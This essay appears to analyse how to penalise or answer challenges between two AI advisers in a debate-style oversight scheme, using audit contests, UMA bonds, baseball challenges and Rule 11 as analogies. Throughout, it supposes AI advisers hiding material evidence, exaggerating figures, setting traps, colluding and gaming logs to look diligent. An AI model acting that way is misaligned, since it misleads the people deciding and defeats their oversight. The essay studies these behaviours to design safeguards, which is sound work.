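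Sherlock, a competing platform, once let researchers choose their own stake. In one contest, they staked amounts such as 27, 50 and 52 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, by writing comments like "Escalate for 52 USDC". They could change the amount or delete the escalation until a 48-hour window closed. If the judge rejected the escalation, Sherlock deducted the stake from the researcher's next payout. The size of a stake could show how confident the challenger is, but only if a larger stake brings a larger reward, because otherwise a sensible challenger will stake as little as it can.

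Sherlock later changed to a fixed charge in reputation points, though it has since retired these contests. Sherlock's *Discussion* describes the charge as non-refundable and says it is meant to discourage unnecessary escalations. A non-refundable charge is a fee, because challengers lose the points even when they are right, so in the formula it adds to *c* instead of *y*.

For B, a fee of 0.19 would raise the threshold to 0.24, the same as a penalty of 0.25 on rejected challenges. But the maintenance record would then be worth 0.56 to B, compared with 0.70 under the penalty. The fee screens out the same weak challenges but takes more from the strong ones, which is the fault Stenberg saw in charging people to report flaws in curl. One advantage of the fee is that it applies whatever the ruling, so it doesn't increase B's gain from swaying the judge.

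Holding the stake in escrow solves the problem of collecting it, because the challenger hands it over before the ruling. UMA, a system that supplies facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain, works this way. Anyone can propose an answer to a question, such as who won an election, by depositing a bond. If nobody disputes the answer within a set period, usually two hours, the system accepts it. A challenger has to deposit an equal bond, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses theirs.

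In the example from UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, each side deposits 10,000 USDC. The winner gets its own bond back plus half of the loser's, and UMA keeps the other half. A disputer therefore stands to gain 5,000 or lose 10,000. If checking the answer costs nothing, it should dispute only if it is at least two-thirds (10,000/15,000) sure of winning. The prediction market Polymarket, which uses UMA to settle bets, says its bond is usually $750 and that the loser's bond is split the same way, so its disputers also need to be two-thirds sure.

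Under this rule, a disputer needs slightly less confidence to challenge when the bond is larger, because the prize grows with the penalty while the cost of investigating stays the same. If investigating an answer costs $100, the threshold is about 0.76 with a $750 bond and about 0.67 with a $10,000 bond. UMA recommends larger bonds when more money depends on the answer, partly because they give disputers a bigger reward for catching a false one. This is close to Polinsky and Rubinfeld's advice to raise the reward and the penalty together.

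UMA's proposers also put money at risk, whereas a charge on rejected challenges falls only on B. Story, a blockchain for registering intellectual property, has a rule that would suit the two advisers better. An owner who wants to contest a dispute must deposit as much as the person who raised it, and loses the deposit if the dispute proves correct. If A had to match B's stake before contesting a challenge, the judge would need to rule only when both advisers thought they had a good chance of winning. They can't both be right about that, so such a dispute would suggest that one of them was mistaken or bluffing.

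### Losing the right to challenge

The overseer can also penalize B for a rejected challenge by reducing the number of challenges B can make later. Major League Baseball adopted a rule of this kind in 2026. A batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the umpire's call of a ball or strike, and an automated system that tracks the pitch makes the ruling. Each team starts the game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

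Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* counts 4,452 challenges through about mid-June, of which 53.3% overturned the umpire's call. The full-season figure was 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). So teams didn't reserve their challenges for calls they were sure about. The formula doesn't imply that they should, since a team whose challenge fails loses only the chance to use it later.

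Losing a challenge matters less as the game goes on, because a leftover challenge is worth nothing once the game ends. Among teams that still had both challenges, 60.2% of attempts succeeded in the first inning, 55.6% in the seventh and 36.3% in the ninth, which is normally the last. The formula predicts this decline as *y* falls towards zero, because a challenge is then worth making at lower odds of success.

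The fall in *y* may not be the whole explanation, since a call late in a close game can also matter more, which raises *x*. Baseball Reference's figures also give this some support, as 46.5% of challenges succeeded in the tensest situations, compared with 51% to 57% in calmer ones.

The formula fits the playoffs less well. Teams challenged more often than in the regular season, as one would expect when each call matters more, but Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) also reports that batters succeeded more often. Their success rate should have fallen if they had only become willing to accept worse odds, so they may have got better at judging pitches.

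Some players also judge their chances better than others, whereas the formula assumes that challengers know their own odds. Up to mid-June, catchers won 59.4% of their challenges and batters won 47.4%, although the team's penalty for a failed challenge is the same whoever makes it.

A limit like this suits two advisers who meet over many decisions, because B would always have something to lose. For a single decision, it has two serious faults. First, B has nothing to lose at its last opportunity to challenge, just as the critics in the Qwen experiment faced no reply when they turned against a solution in their final turn. Second, if B has used up its challenges on two honest mistakes, it can't tell the official about the maintenance record even if it is certain, and the official would approve a plan that should fail the test.

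### Who should receive a forfeited stake

In Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model, the losing claimant pays the injurer. Here, the equivalent is a failed challenger paying A. A then earns something back from failed challenges and loses less overall by hiding evidence, although the payment seems fair because A had to answer a bad challenge. In their lawsuit example, if the loser paid the court instead, an award of $162,500 and a penalty of about $41,000 would keep the weak claimant out and leave the injurer with the same expected bill of $75,000. Both amounts are lower than when the injurer receives the penalty.

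Paying A would also give it a reason to set traps. It could leave out a document with an alarming title and harmless contents, wait for B to challenge the omission, and collect the stake. After losing a few stakes this way, B might become wary of challenging, and A could then leave out the maintenance record with less risk. The same trick works if B has a limited number of challenges, because A can get B to waste them.

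UMA gives a different reason for not paying the winner the loser's whole bond. Someone who proposes a false answer and sees that an honest disputer has noticed could rush to dispute their own answer first. If winners took everything, this person would lose one bond and win it back. Because UMA keeps half, the trick costs 5,000 USDC in its example. Similarly, if two AI advisers secretly cooperated or belonged to the same company, a stake that passed from B to A would leave the pair no worse off, so it couldn't deter them.

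The overseer could keep the stake, but an overseer that is also the judge would profit from every rejection. It seems safer to send the money to someone with no part in the decision, or to destroy it. If A's costs in answering are substantial, the overseer could repay only those costs, which would leave A little to gain from a trap.

When the stake is training reward, the overseer can subtract it from B's score without giving it to anyone. In a strictly zero-sum game like Kenton and colleagues' debates, however, a penalty on B would go to A and give A the same reason to set traps. To prevent that, the overseer would have to let the two scores add up to less after a rejected challenge.

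### Challengers with little to lose, or little to stake

Polinsky and Rubinfeld deliberately ignore limits on what people can afford. A claimant with an excellent case who can't pay $46,000 may not dare to sue, and an escrowed stake would exclude them entirely. UMA acknowledges that a very high bond may make false answers difficult to dispute. If the overseer instead collects a fine afterwards, someone with no money can make bad challenges and never pay.

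Some audit platforms use a researcher's past accuracy instead of money to limit disputes. Code4rena calculates the share of a researcher's serious findings that judges accepted as valid. For contests starting on or after January 8, 2026, only researchers who have verified their identity and submitted tax details can post comments disputing a judge's decisions. They can post one if their share is below 0.2, three if it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and any number if it is higher. In Cyfrin's CodeHawks contests, researchers can file appeals about other people's findings only if they have earned at least $200 in earlier contests and at least a fifth of their submissions were valid.

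A rule like this lets a poor but accurate challenger speak freely. It is harder on newcomers, who may find something important before they have a record. Code4rena allows verified newcomers a single comment, which is a reasonable compromise, and an overseer could give a new AI adviser a similar allowance.

An AI system in training can't run out of money, so the overseer can subtract 0.25 from its score for a rejected challenge unless scores can't go below zero, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates. In that case, the overseer can give B 0.25 when it makes no challenge, 1.25 when the judge upholds one and 0 when the judge rejects one. Compared with making no challenge, B still gains 1 or loses 0.25. Many training methods respond only to differences between scores, so B should learn the same behaviour.

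After training, subtracting points from B does nothing unless the developer trains it again. Once an adviser is deployed, its operator would probably have to stake money on its behalf. The effect of the charge would then depend partly on the operator's wealth, and B's behaviour would change only if the operator retrained or reinstructed it in response.

### Fear of losing

The formula also assumes that challengers care only about the average result. Many people would refuse a bet with a good average if they could lose a lot. Suppose B pays 0.05 to challenge, earns 1 if the challenge is upheld and loses a further 0.25 if it is rejected, but feels every loss as if it were twice as large. B then needs about a 0.39 chance of success to make a challenge worthwhile, instead of 0.24. If it found a material document but thought it had only a 0.35 chance of convincing the judge, it would keep quiet.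 Taken literally, Polinsky and Rubinfeld's reasoning implies that the award and the penalty should be as large as possible, but they name fairness and the burden of risk as reasons not to do this.

Standard training methods push a model towards the highest average score, so they give it no reason to avoid risking a penalty when the risk raises that average. The resulting model may still be too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when they are unsure. Without a stated threshold, Google's Gemma 27B tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers told it how much confidence to require, it was moderately too cautious, because it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it gave the stated threshold.

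Gemma was following an instruction, not learning from a penalty, so the result doesn't show what B would do after training. It does suggest that a model told to challenge above 0.24 may not do exactly that. The overseer could measure the level at which B starts to challenge and lower the penalty if that level is too high.

A penalty could also silence B early in training, when it is likely to be bad at choosing challenges. If the judge upholds only one in ten of its early attempts, then with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.25, B loses 0.125 per attempt on average. B may therefore stop challenging before it has learned to tell the maintenance record from the soil survey, and once it stops, it gets no more rulings to learn from. The overseer could start with no penalty and raise it as B improves, but B would then begin training under the same one-sided reward that led Kenton and colleagues'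 critic to object to almost everything.

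## The case for punishing only baseless challenges

An overseer who penalizes every rejected challenge treats one that nearly succeeded the same as a baseless one. The alternative is to penalize B only when its challenge fails badly. If the judge finds that the document came close to changing the decision, B probably made the challenge in good faith, but if the document hardly bears on the plan, B probably knew that when it made the challenge. This rule leaves some weak challenges unpunished, but an adviser with a decent but uncertain case faces less risk of a penalty.

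Bebchuk and Chang (1994) model this intuition in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*. Like Polinsky and Rubinfeld, who adjust how much losers pay, they write about lawsuits, but they look mainly at which losers should pay.

### What winning and losing leave out

Every case in the model has a strength, a number that sums up its merits. In an accident case, it might be how far the defendant's precautions fell short of what the law requires. The plaintiff ought to win if the strength is above a fixed standard. The plaintiff knows the strength, but the court sees it with a random error. A suit is "meritorious" if the plaintiff thinks it deserves to win and "frivolous" otherwise, regardless of how the case ends.

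If the court made no errors, the British rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, would be perfect. Nobody would bring a frivolous suit, because it would be sure to lose, and every meritorious suit would be worth bringing, because the winner would recover its costs. The American rule, under which each side pays its own costs, would also deter frivolous suits, but it would deter meritorious suits that cost more to bring than they could win.

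Once the court can err, neither rule works reliably. Ideally, the plaintiff in a case exactly at the standard should just break even, so that every stronger case is worth bringing and every weaker one isn't. If the court is equally likely to err in either direction, this plaintiff wins half the time. Under the American rule, the plaintiff then breaks even only if their own costs are half the award. Under the British rule, they break even only if the two sides' costs together equal the award. Legal costs would match either figure only by luck. When costs are lower, people gamble on frivolous suits, and when they are higher, people give up on some meritorious ones.

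### How badly a challenge failed

The court knows who won and roughly how close the case was. A judge ruling on B's challenges has the same kind of information about each one.

Suppose a challenge has true strength *s*, and the standard is 0, so the omitted evidence is material if *s* is above 0. The judge sees *s* plus an error equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and rejects the challenge if the total is below 0. A challenge of strength 5 fails one time in four, and never by more than 5. A challenge of strength −5 fails three times in four, and by more than 5 half the time. Rejection alone is therefore weak evidence of what B believed, but rejection by a wide margin is fairly strong evidence.

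Suppose B earns 10 if the judge upholds its challenge and spends 2 on making it. Its chance of winning is (10 + *s*)/20. With no penalty, it expects to gain

10 × (10 + *s*)/20 − 2

which is above zero whenever *s* is above −6. B would make many challenges that it knows to be undeserving.

A flat penalty of 6 on every rejection stops this. A borderline challenge, with *s* = 0, wins half the time, so B expects 5 from the reward, loses 3 to the penalty and spends 2, netting zero. A penalty of 12 that applies only when the judge sees less than −5 has the same cut-off, because the judge sees a borderline challenge as below −5 one time in four, which makes the expected penalty 3 again.

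| True strength | Chance of winning | Net gain, no penalty | Net gain, 6 on every rejection | Net gain, 12 only below −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.20 | 0 | −4.8 | −6.6 |
| −3 | 0.35 | 1.5 | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

Both penalties deter the same challenges, but the flat penalty also reduces what B nets from good ones. For a challenge of strength 5, B nets 4 under the flat penalty and 5.5 when the penalty applies only to bad failures. The second figure is the same as with no penalty, because the judge can never see a challenge that strong as worse than −5. Penalizing only bad failures therefore gives B more reason to search A's archive for serious omissions.

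The difference matters more if B is averse to losses. Suppose, as before, that it counts every loss as twice as large. Under the flat penalty, B then keeps quiet about any challenge weaker than about 3.3. If only bad failures are penalized, it keeps quiet only below about 2.2. Both rules deter some true challenges, but the flat penalty deters more.

An overseer that wanted to hear somewhat doubtful challenges, from −2 upwards, could keep the penalty at 12 and apply it only below about −8.7. Bebchuk and Chang suggest similar leniency towards lawsuits that are likely to lose but test a new legal theory. The flood-defence official might also want this leniency, since silence about the maintenance record did more harm than exaggeration about the survey.

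The margin is also useful for rewards. If searching the archive raised the cost of a challenge from 2 to 6, B wouldn't make a borderline challenge, even without a penalty. The overseer could restore the cut-off to 0 by refunding the 6 whenever the judge sees a strength above about 6.7.

All this requires the overseer to know how large the judge's errors are. If they run from −20 to 20 and the overseer leaves the line at −5, the cut-off rises to about 2.7 and B withholds some deserving challenges. If they run only from −5 to 5, the cut-off falls to about −1.4 and B brings some undeserving ones. The flat penalty of 6 gives a cut-off of 0 in both cases, because a borderline challenge still wins half the time. Bebchuk and Chang think courts need only a rough idea of their errors, since mistakes about whom to charge would tend to cancel out unless they were biased in one direction. That seems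 optimistic for a new AI judge whose errors nobody has measured.

### Why the soil survey would escape

A bigger difficulty in applying this to B is that plaintiffs in the model decide only whether to sue. They can't change what the court sees, whereas B can describe the soil survey however it likes.

The survey lowers the estimate to 0.66 and the official's threshold is 0.60, so B's challenge fails by only 0.06. If B had invented the survey, the estimate would have stayed at 0.70 and the challenge would have failed by 0.10. A's file was already close to the threshold, so almost any failed challenge to it would fall only slightly short. A rule that exempted failures of up to 0.10 would let B invent documents without penalty.

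The gap between the 0.40 B claimed and the 0.66 the judge found shows that B exaggerated. To use that gap, the overseer has to make B commit to a figure in advance and hold B responsible for how it reached that figure. American federal courts do something similar by requiring lawyers to sign their filings.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (U.S. Code, 2022) applies to complaints, motions and other papers filed in federal civil cases. The party's lawyer must sign each paper, or the party must if it has no lawyer. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies, to the best of their belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay; that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing the law; that its factual claims have evidence behind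 them; and that its denials are warranted.

The signer can mark a factual claim as likely to have support after further investigation. The committee added this option in 1993 because people sometimes have good reason to believe something before they can get the documents that prove it. It warned that the option does not permit claims without any basis, and that anyone who investigates and finds no support must stop pressing the claim.

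B's certificate would state that the survey exists, that A's file doesn't contain it, and that it lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to a specific figure. B would attach its working and mark whatever it hadn't checked. A figure is better than a phrase like "casts serious doubt on the plan" because the judge could never show that such a phrase was wrong. B wouldn't be liable just because the judge arrived at a different number. The committee similarly treats a signature as certifying that there is evidence for a claim, not that the claim will win.

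Rule 11 also binds the side that answers. A party can't deny an allegation it knows to be true, though it may deny one if it has reasonable grounds for doubt. A would have to certify its reply in the same way, so it too would face a penalty if it told the official that no survey existed while holding a copy.

The analogy is incomplete, however, because Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents. Other rules deal with withheld evidence. Rule 11 is therefore a model for policing accusations in general, but it doesn't show how courts handle accusations about omissions.

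### Honest but careless

The earliest version of Rule 11 allowed discipline only for wilful violations. By 1983 the committee had concluded that the rule wasn't deterring abuse, partly because judges were reluctant to use it. The 1983 version dropped the need for wilfulness, required a reasonable inquiry before signing, and obliged judges to sanction every violation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc., et al* (1991) shows what this meant in practice. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them, so that anyone who copied a directory would copy the errors too. In 1986 it accused a competitor of copying ten of these errors. A judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error.

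It turned out that an employee had drawn up the list of planted errors after publication, by comparing the directory with the questionnaires businesses had filled in. Some of the mistakes were in the questionnaires, and other staff had already corrected them. The competitor had simply printed accurate listings. (The tenth listing really was false, but only because Business Guides had sent the competitor a questionnaire for a company that didn't exist.)

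The magistrate who investigated accepted this account of the nine errors but still recommended sanctions, because a proper check would have caught them. The trial judge dismissed the suit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66 for its competitor's expenses. The Supreme Court agreed that good faith was no defence and that the test was whether the signer had made a reasonable inquiry.

A rule like this excuses honest mistakes only when the adviser was careful. Suppose B assumed that soft clay ran under the whole embankment. If the survey included a map showing otherwise and B never opened it, the challenge was baseless, even if B was sincere. If the map was ambiguous, B made a reasonable error and should not be penalised. Penalising carelessness needn't silence B, since B can avoid the penalty by checking its work.

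This approach suits AI advisers because the judge only has to establish what B examined, not what B believed. Courts have trouble establishing what a lawyer examined, because Rule 11 doesn't make lawyers reveal confidential conversations with clients to justify a filing. But an overseer could log every document B opened and every calculation it ran. The 1983 committee's warning against hindsight would still apply, so the judge should assess B's figure in light of what B could have known at the time and how long it had to look.

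The Supreme Court's decision also limits how far Bebchuk and Chang's model describes the real Rule 11. They treat the rule as making some losers pay the other side's fees, which was the sanction courts most often chose. In the Court's view, sanctions depend on whether a particular filing was well founded, not on who wins. A plaintiff can win a case and still be penalised for one baseless motion. An overseer could likewise uphold B's challenge over the maintenance record and penalise B for certifying 0.30 when B's own working gave 0.45. A charge on rejected challenges would not penalise that exaggeration, because the challenge was upheld.

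### A chance to withdraw

Under the 1983 version, people sometimes kept doubtful claims because they feared that dropping one would look like an admission. The committee responded in 1993 with a "safe harbor", which requires anyone seeking sanctions to send the motion to the opponent and wait 21 days before filing it. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the disputed claim in that time, the motion can't be filed. The committee also made the duty a continuing one, so a lawyer who keeps arguing a point after learning that it is wrong violates the rule, even if the point looked sound at first.

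B could have a similar period to withdraw its challenge over the survey or correct its figure from 0.40 to 0.66. Being able to correct a figure is especially useful for true challenges. If B certifies that the maintenance record lowers the chance of success to 0.30 and then corrects this to 0.45, the omission is still material and B can keep its whole reward. The official ends up with the right number, which matters more to the decision than punishing B. An AI adviser might need only minutes for this, but the period should be long enough for B to redo its calculations.

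Justice Antonin Scalia thought that letting people withdraw filings without penalty would make the rule ineffective. In a dissent printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1993), he argued that people could now file reckless papers knowing they had "nothing to lose", because they could withdraw them as soon as anyone objected. By then the court and the opponent would already have spent time and money.

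For example, suppose as before that an upheld challenge earns B 1 and the effort of making one subtracts 0.05. Suppose also that A catches the exaggeration about the survey four times in five, and that the judge believes B if A doesn't object. If B can withdraw without penalty whenever A catches the exaggeration, B's challenge is upheld one time in five and B is never penalized. Its expected gain is 0.15, the same as when there was no penalty. Raising the penalty for rejected challenges wouldn't help, since B would always withdraw in time.

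Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, makes the same objection about lawyers who file citations invented by AI. In one hypothetical case, a lawyer withdraws a brief full of fake cases within the 21-day withdrawal period, receives no penalty, keeps working the same way and files another. Rodriguez would abolish the withdrawal period for invented citations. That makes sense for inventions, which an adviser can detect in its own work before it speaks, but less sense for estimates such as 0.66, which B might sincerely revise after hearing from A.

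Partial withdrawal also causes problems. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which lawyers filed several notices correcting fictitious citations, but the other side still asked for sanctions because the lawyers hadn't corrected all of them. If B has to fix only the errors A notices, B will leave the rest uncorrected. The overseer should require B to recheck and recertify the whole challenge.

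Withdrawing a challenge could carry a small penalty. On the figures above, about 0.19 would be enough to stop B from gambling on the survey. The penalty for standing by a baseless challenge could then be much higher, perhaps 1, so that B would still have good reason to back down. Alternatively, B could be penalized for withdrawing only after A objects, so that it could correct mistakes it found on its own without penalty.

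The overseer could also count how many challenges each adviser withdraws. The SEC (2022), the US financial regulator, pays awards to whistleblowers and can permanently bar people who submit frivolous applications for them. It first warns the applicant, who generally has 30 days to withdraw the application without it counting towards a bar. An overseer could be a little stricter and forgive only the first few withdrawals. If an adviser withdraws one challenge in ten, it is probably correcting mistakes, but a rate of nine in ten probably means it is waiting to see what A misses.

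### How large the penalty should be

Since 1993, a sanction under Rule 11 can be no heavier than needed to deter the offender, and others in a similar position, from doing the same. Judges may impose one but no longer have to. A fine normally goes to the court, and the opponent receives money only if deterrence requires it, and then no more than the expenses the violation directly caused. Judges can also choose a non-monetary sanction, such as a reprimand or compulsory training. They can weigh whether the violation was wilful, whether it was part of a pattern and how much the offender can afford.

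Much of this carries over to AI advisers. The overseer should set the smallest penalty that stops B from certifying figures it can't support, and raise it if B keeps doing so. Sending the penalty to a third party, or to no one, avoids giving A a reason to set traps. Compulsory training applies more literally to an AI adviser, since its developer can retrain it on the cases it got wrong. Judges must explain in writing what the offender did and why it broke the rule, and a similar explanation would give the developer something specific to train on.

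Bebchuk and Chang doubt that anyone can fit a sanction to an individual offender. A court doesn't know how confident a particular plaintiff was, and a plaintiff deciding whether to sue responds to the whole range of sanctions that seem possible at the time, not to the one the court later picks. This is a good reason to announce a schedule of penalties in advance.

Scalia also wanted sanctions to stay mandatory, because judges dislike punishing people they know and are more aware of the time a sanction takes than of the good it does. A training program can avoid that reluctance by applying penalties automatically. But automatic penalties also remove the judge's freedom to excuse an unusual case, so the definition of "baseless" has to be right from the start.

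### The cost of deciding what is baseless

In *Business Guides*, an hour on the telephone showed that nine accusations were false. Deciding whether to penalize the company that made them took three hearings before the magistrate, two rulings by the trial judge, an appeal and a Supreme Court decision, which came more than four years after the company sued. Lawyers call this satellite litigation, a second dispute about how someone conducted the first. The 1983 committee foresaw this problem and told judges to rely as far as possible on papers already before them.

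An AI judge would be quicker but would still have more work to do than under a flat charge. It must estimate how far B's figure was from the right one and decide whether a reasonable adviser could have reached that figure from the same documents. For the soil survey, the second question may be as hard to answer as the engineering question. The overseer can save effort by having the judge consider the second question only when the gap is large, though B could then exaggerate somewhat without being punished.

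Checking for invented evidence takes much less effort, since someone only has to look for the document. Even so, the duty to sign filings hasn't kept invented citations out of American courts. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that despite warnings and news coverage the problem "shows no sign of abating". The fines in the cases that Rodriguez collected ranged from $250 to $7,500, which may be too little to deter lawyers when AI tools save them so much time. These cases involve people who failed to check a machine's output, so they show only that certification is weak when the penalty is small and checking is a nuisance. An AI adviser that can check its own citations in seconds has less excuse, and the overseer can run the same check on every challenge.

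### Accusations about accusations

If A gains when the judge declares a challenge baseless, A has the same incentive to exaggerate as B had. Suppose B certifies 0.43 for the maintenance record and the right figure is 0.45. A could call this small error a reckless falsehood. The official would then have to deal with a dispute about B's honesty as well as the original dispute about the omission.

The 1993 committee had seen enough of these abuses to list them. It said lawyers should not ask for sanctions over trivial violations, to advertise the merits of their own case, to extract an unjust settlement, or to "intimidate an adversary into withdrawing contentions that are fairly debatable". Intimidation is the most worrying for an overseer, and the withdrawal period may make it easier. A can threaten B with a heavy penalty over the maintenance record and remind it that withdrawing carries little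 or no penalty. If B is cautious, it might drop a true challenge, and the official would never hear of it.

The committee remedied this by making motions for sanctions subject to Rule 11 themselves and letting the judge award expenses to whichever side won the motion. The overseer could likewise require A to certify how far B's figure was off, and penalise A if its accusation was baseless. Allowing further accusations about A's accusation would be unwise.

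Another option is to leave penalties to the judge and give A nothing for requesting them. In most of the cases Rodriguez lists, the court raised the fake citations itself, so a judge can do this when falsehoods are easy to check. Exaggerations are harder for a judge to catch, and A is better placed to spot them. Scalia similarly predicted that opponents who could no longer expect to recover their expenses would have less reason to alert the court. But A doesn't need a reward to object to B's figure, because A already gains if the challenge fails.

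When a judge starts the process, Rule 11 gives the accused lawyer no time to withdraw the filing. The Second Circuit (2003), another federal appeals court, therefore required proof of bad faith in such cases. Other courts disagree, and Rodriguez would apply the ordinary test of reasonable inquiry to all of them. For an AI adviser, the simpler solution is to offer the same chance to withdraw no matter who raises the problem.

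### Staying just inside the line

Wherever the overseer draws the line between an acceptable error and a baseless claim, B can safely exaggerate up to it. Suppose the overseer ignores gaps of up to 0.10 between the certified figure and the judge's. B knows that the survey lowers the estimate to 0.66, but it can certify 0.57 without risk. That is below 0.60, so the omission now looks material. B has exaggerated much less than when it said 0.40, but the effect is the same if the judge believes it.

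A narrower tolerance would help, but it would also punish honest errors, and near the threshold even 0.07 is enough to change the decision. The overseer could instead drop the tolerance and charge B in proportion to the gap. Bebchuk and Chang allow for something similar, letting the payment to the plaintiff vary continuously with the strength the court sees. B would then pay for every hundredth it added. But it would also pay a little on almost every honest challenge, since two estimates rarely agree exactly, and the overseer would have to raise the reward to compensate.

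In the example with errors between −10 and 10, suppose that emphatic wording raises the strength the judge sees by 1. For a challenge of strength 6, B gains 0.8 from this wording under the flat penalty, but only 0.5 if the penalty applies just to bad failures, because B is in no danger of a bad failure. For a borderline challenge, B gains 0.8 under the flat penalty and 1.1 if only bad failures are punished. Punishing only bad failures therefore makes B more candid about strong evidence but less candid about borderline evidence, where the official most needs an accurate figure.

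B might also learn to pass the test for a reasonable inquiry without inquiring. It could open every page of the survey just so that the log shows it did, run several calculations and certify the most alarming, or mark every claim as likely to gain support later. The judge can counter some of this by requiring B to submit all its calculations and by redoing a few. But a judge who doesn't understand soil mechanics may not recognise that B's assumption about the clay is unreasonable. A wrote the case for approving the plan, so it has a strong incentive to point this out.

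## The case for letting the accused adviser answer

A knows why it left the soil survey out, can probably tell whether B's assumption about the clay is reasonable, and loses if B's challenge succeeds. The overseer could therefore let A make a rebuttal, a reply that the judge hears before ruling. If A reliably exposes exaggeration, B no longer benefits from exaggerating, and the overseer may not need a penalty. Without a penalty, B would not be deterred from raising the maintenance record.

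### The soil survey in one exchange

Suppose B claims in its challenge that the survey of the 1,500-metre embankment found soft clay, and that this lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.40. To rule on the challenge alone, the judge has to know how much soft clay matters.

A replies that the survey's map shows clay under only 200 metres of the embankment. A accepts that clay under the whole embankment would lower the chance by 0.30, as B claims, but 200 metres is two-fifteenths of the length. If the risk grows in proportion to the length affected, the drop is two-fifteenths of 0.30, or 0.04. The estimate becomes 0.66, still above the official's threshold of 0.60, so the omission wasn't material.

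The judge can now check the main point on a map. B might fairly object that an embankment fails at its weakest point, so the proportional calculation favors A too much. The judge might need an engineer to settle that. But the two sides would now agree on where the clay is, and the engineer would have one narrow question to answer.

### When opposed interests are enough

Milgrom and Roberts make the best-known theoretical case for relying on exchanges like this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; published in a journal in 1986). They find that competition between interested parties generally doesn't bring out all the relevant evidence if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and for suspicion about what each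 side is hiding.

The argument rules out mistakes one at a time. Suppose the official is about to make a different decision from the one that all the evidence would support. If one adviser prefers the better-informed decision and has the evidence that would produce it, that adviser will show the evidence, so the official can't end up making the mistake. For example, A produces the map if the official is about to turn down the plan because of the survey, and B produces the maintenance record if the official is about to approve the plan without knowing about it.

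This depends on both advisers having the same information. Most earlier models of competing advisers assume that they do, as Kartik and colleagues point out. A challenge partly meets this condition, because once B produces the survey, both advisers have it. But if A also has a second survey that found clay elsewhere, A won't mention it, and B can't because B doesn't have it.

At least one adviser must also support the right decision. This is always true when opposed advisers argue over a yes-or-no choice, but it may not be when there is a third option. For example, if the official would do best to dismiss both advisers and hire an independent engineer, neither adviser has any reason to suggest it.

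The hardest assumption to meet is that the evidence is verifiable and that the decision maker can see what it implies. The parties in the model can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. B's survey is genuine, but the 0.40 in the challenge is false. The unsophisticated decision maker in the argument doesn't think about the advisers' motives, but draws the right conclusion from evidence once someone shows it. More evidence from A may not help an official who can't interpret the survey.

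In Kartik and colleagues' model, when showing evidence is a burden to advisers, reducing that burden can leave an official with two advisers worse off, which couldn't happen with one adviser. The advisers in the model show their evidence once and at the same time, so neither can reply, but the result is still a reason not to assume that making it easier to speak always helps.

### When exaggeration has a price

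Sanesi and Vaccari's *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) studies something closer to B's 0.40. Its advisers report a number to someone making a yes-or-no decision. They can lie, but a bigger lie hurts them more, for instance by doing more damage to their reputation. A second adviser with the opposite bias can restrain the first, but it can also mislead the decision maker. The second adviser reliably helps when lying would hurt it enough. In the extreme case, where two well-informed advisers would be hurt too much for any lie to be worthwhile, the decision maker can always make the right choice, as *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) notes.

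Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each adviser and that each hundredth of exaggeration carries a penalty of 0.15. Neither adviser would then exaggerate a figure by more than six hundredths, even if it were certain to win. B would need to lower the survey's 0.66 to 0.59, and the penalty for those seven hundredths is 1.05, so it wouldn't do so. A would need to raise the maintenance record's 0.45 to 0.60, for a penalty of 2.25. But if the survey had lowered the estimate to 0.62, B could get below the threshold for a penalty of 0.45, and might well try.

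Sanesi and Vaccari's competitive outcome has the same pattern. Both advisers report truthfully when the facts are far from the threshold, and both sometimes lie when the facts are close to it. A rebuttal should therefore be most reliable in clear-cut cases, when the official least needs it. The model also weakens the case for rebuttals, because a sufficiently sceptical decision maker can do better with one adviser than with two. But when the advisers are mirror images of each other, two are better than one under the rule Sanesi and Vaccari use to choose among the many possible outcomes.

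### Rebuttals in AI debates

In most of the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the judge ruled straight after the critic's objection. In another version, the solver could reply before the ruling. The rebuttal had a word limit, like the critique, and earned the same reward as the original solution. They prompted the solver to argue as hard as it could against the critique. They instructed the judge to ignore who spoke last and to remember that the solver would defend a wrong answer as well as a right one.

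Preliminary runs found no advantage from the rebuttal with the standard judge, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone and whose rulings stayed accurate without a rebuttal. The rebuttal did help the weakened judge, whose private reasoning the researchers had switched off. Its rulings stayed most accurate with a critique and a rebuttal, were less accurate with only a critique, and were least accurate when it heard only the solver. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the solver facing the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the one facing the standard judge without a rebuttal.

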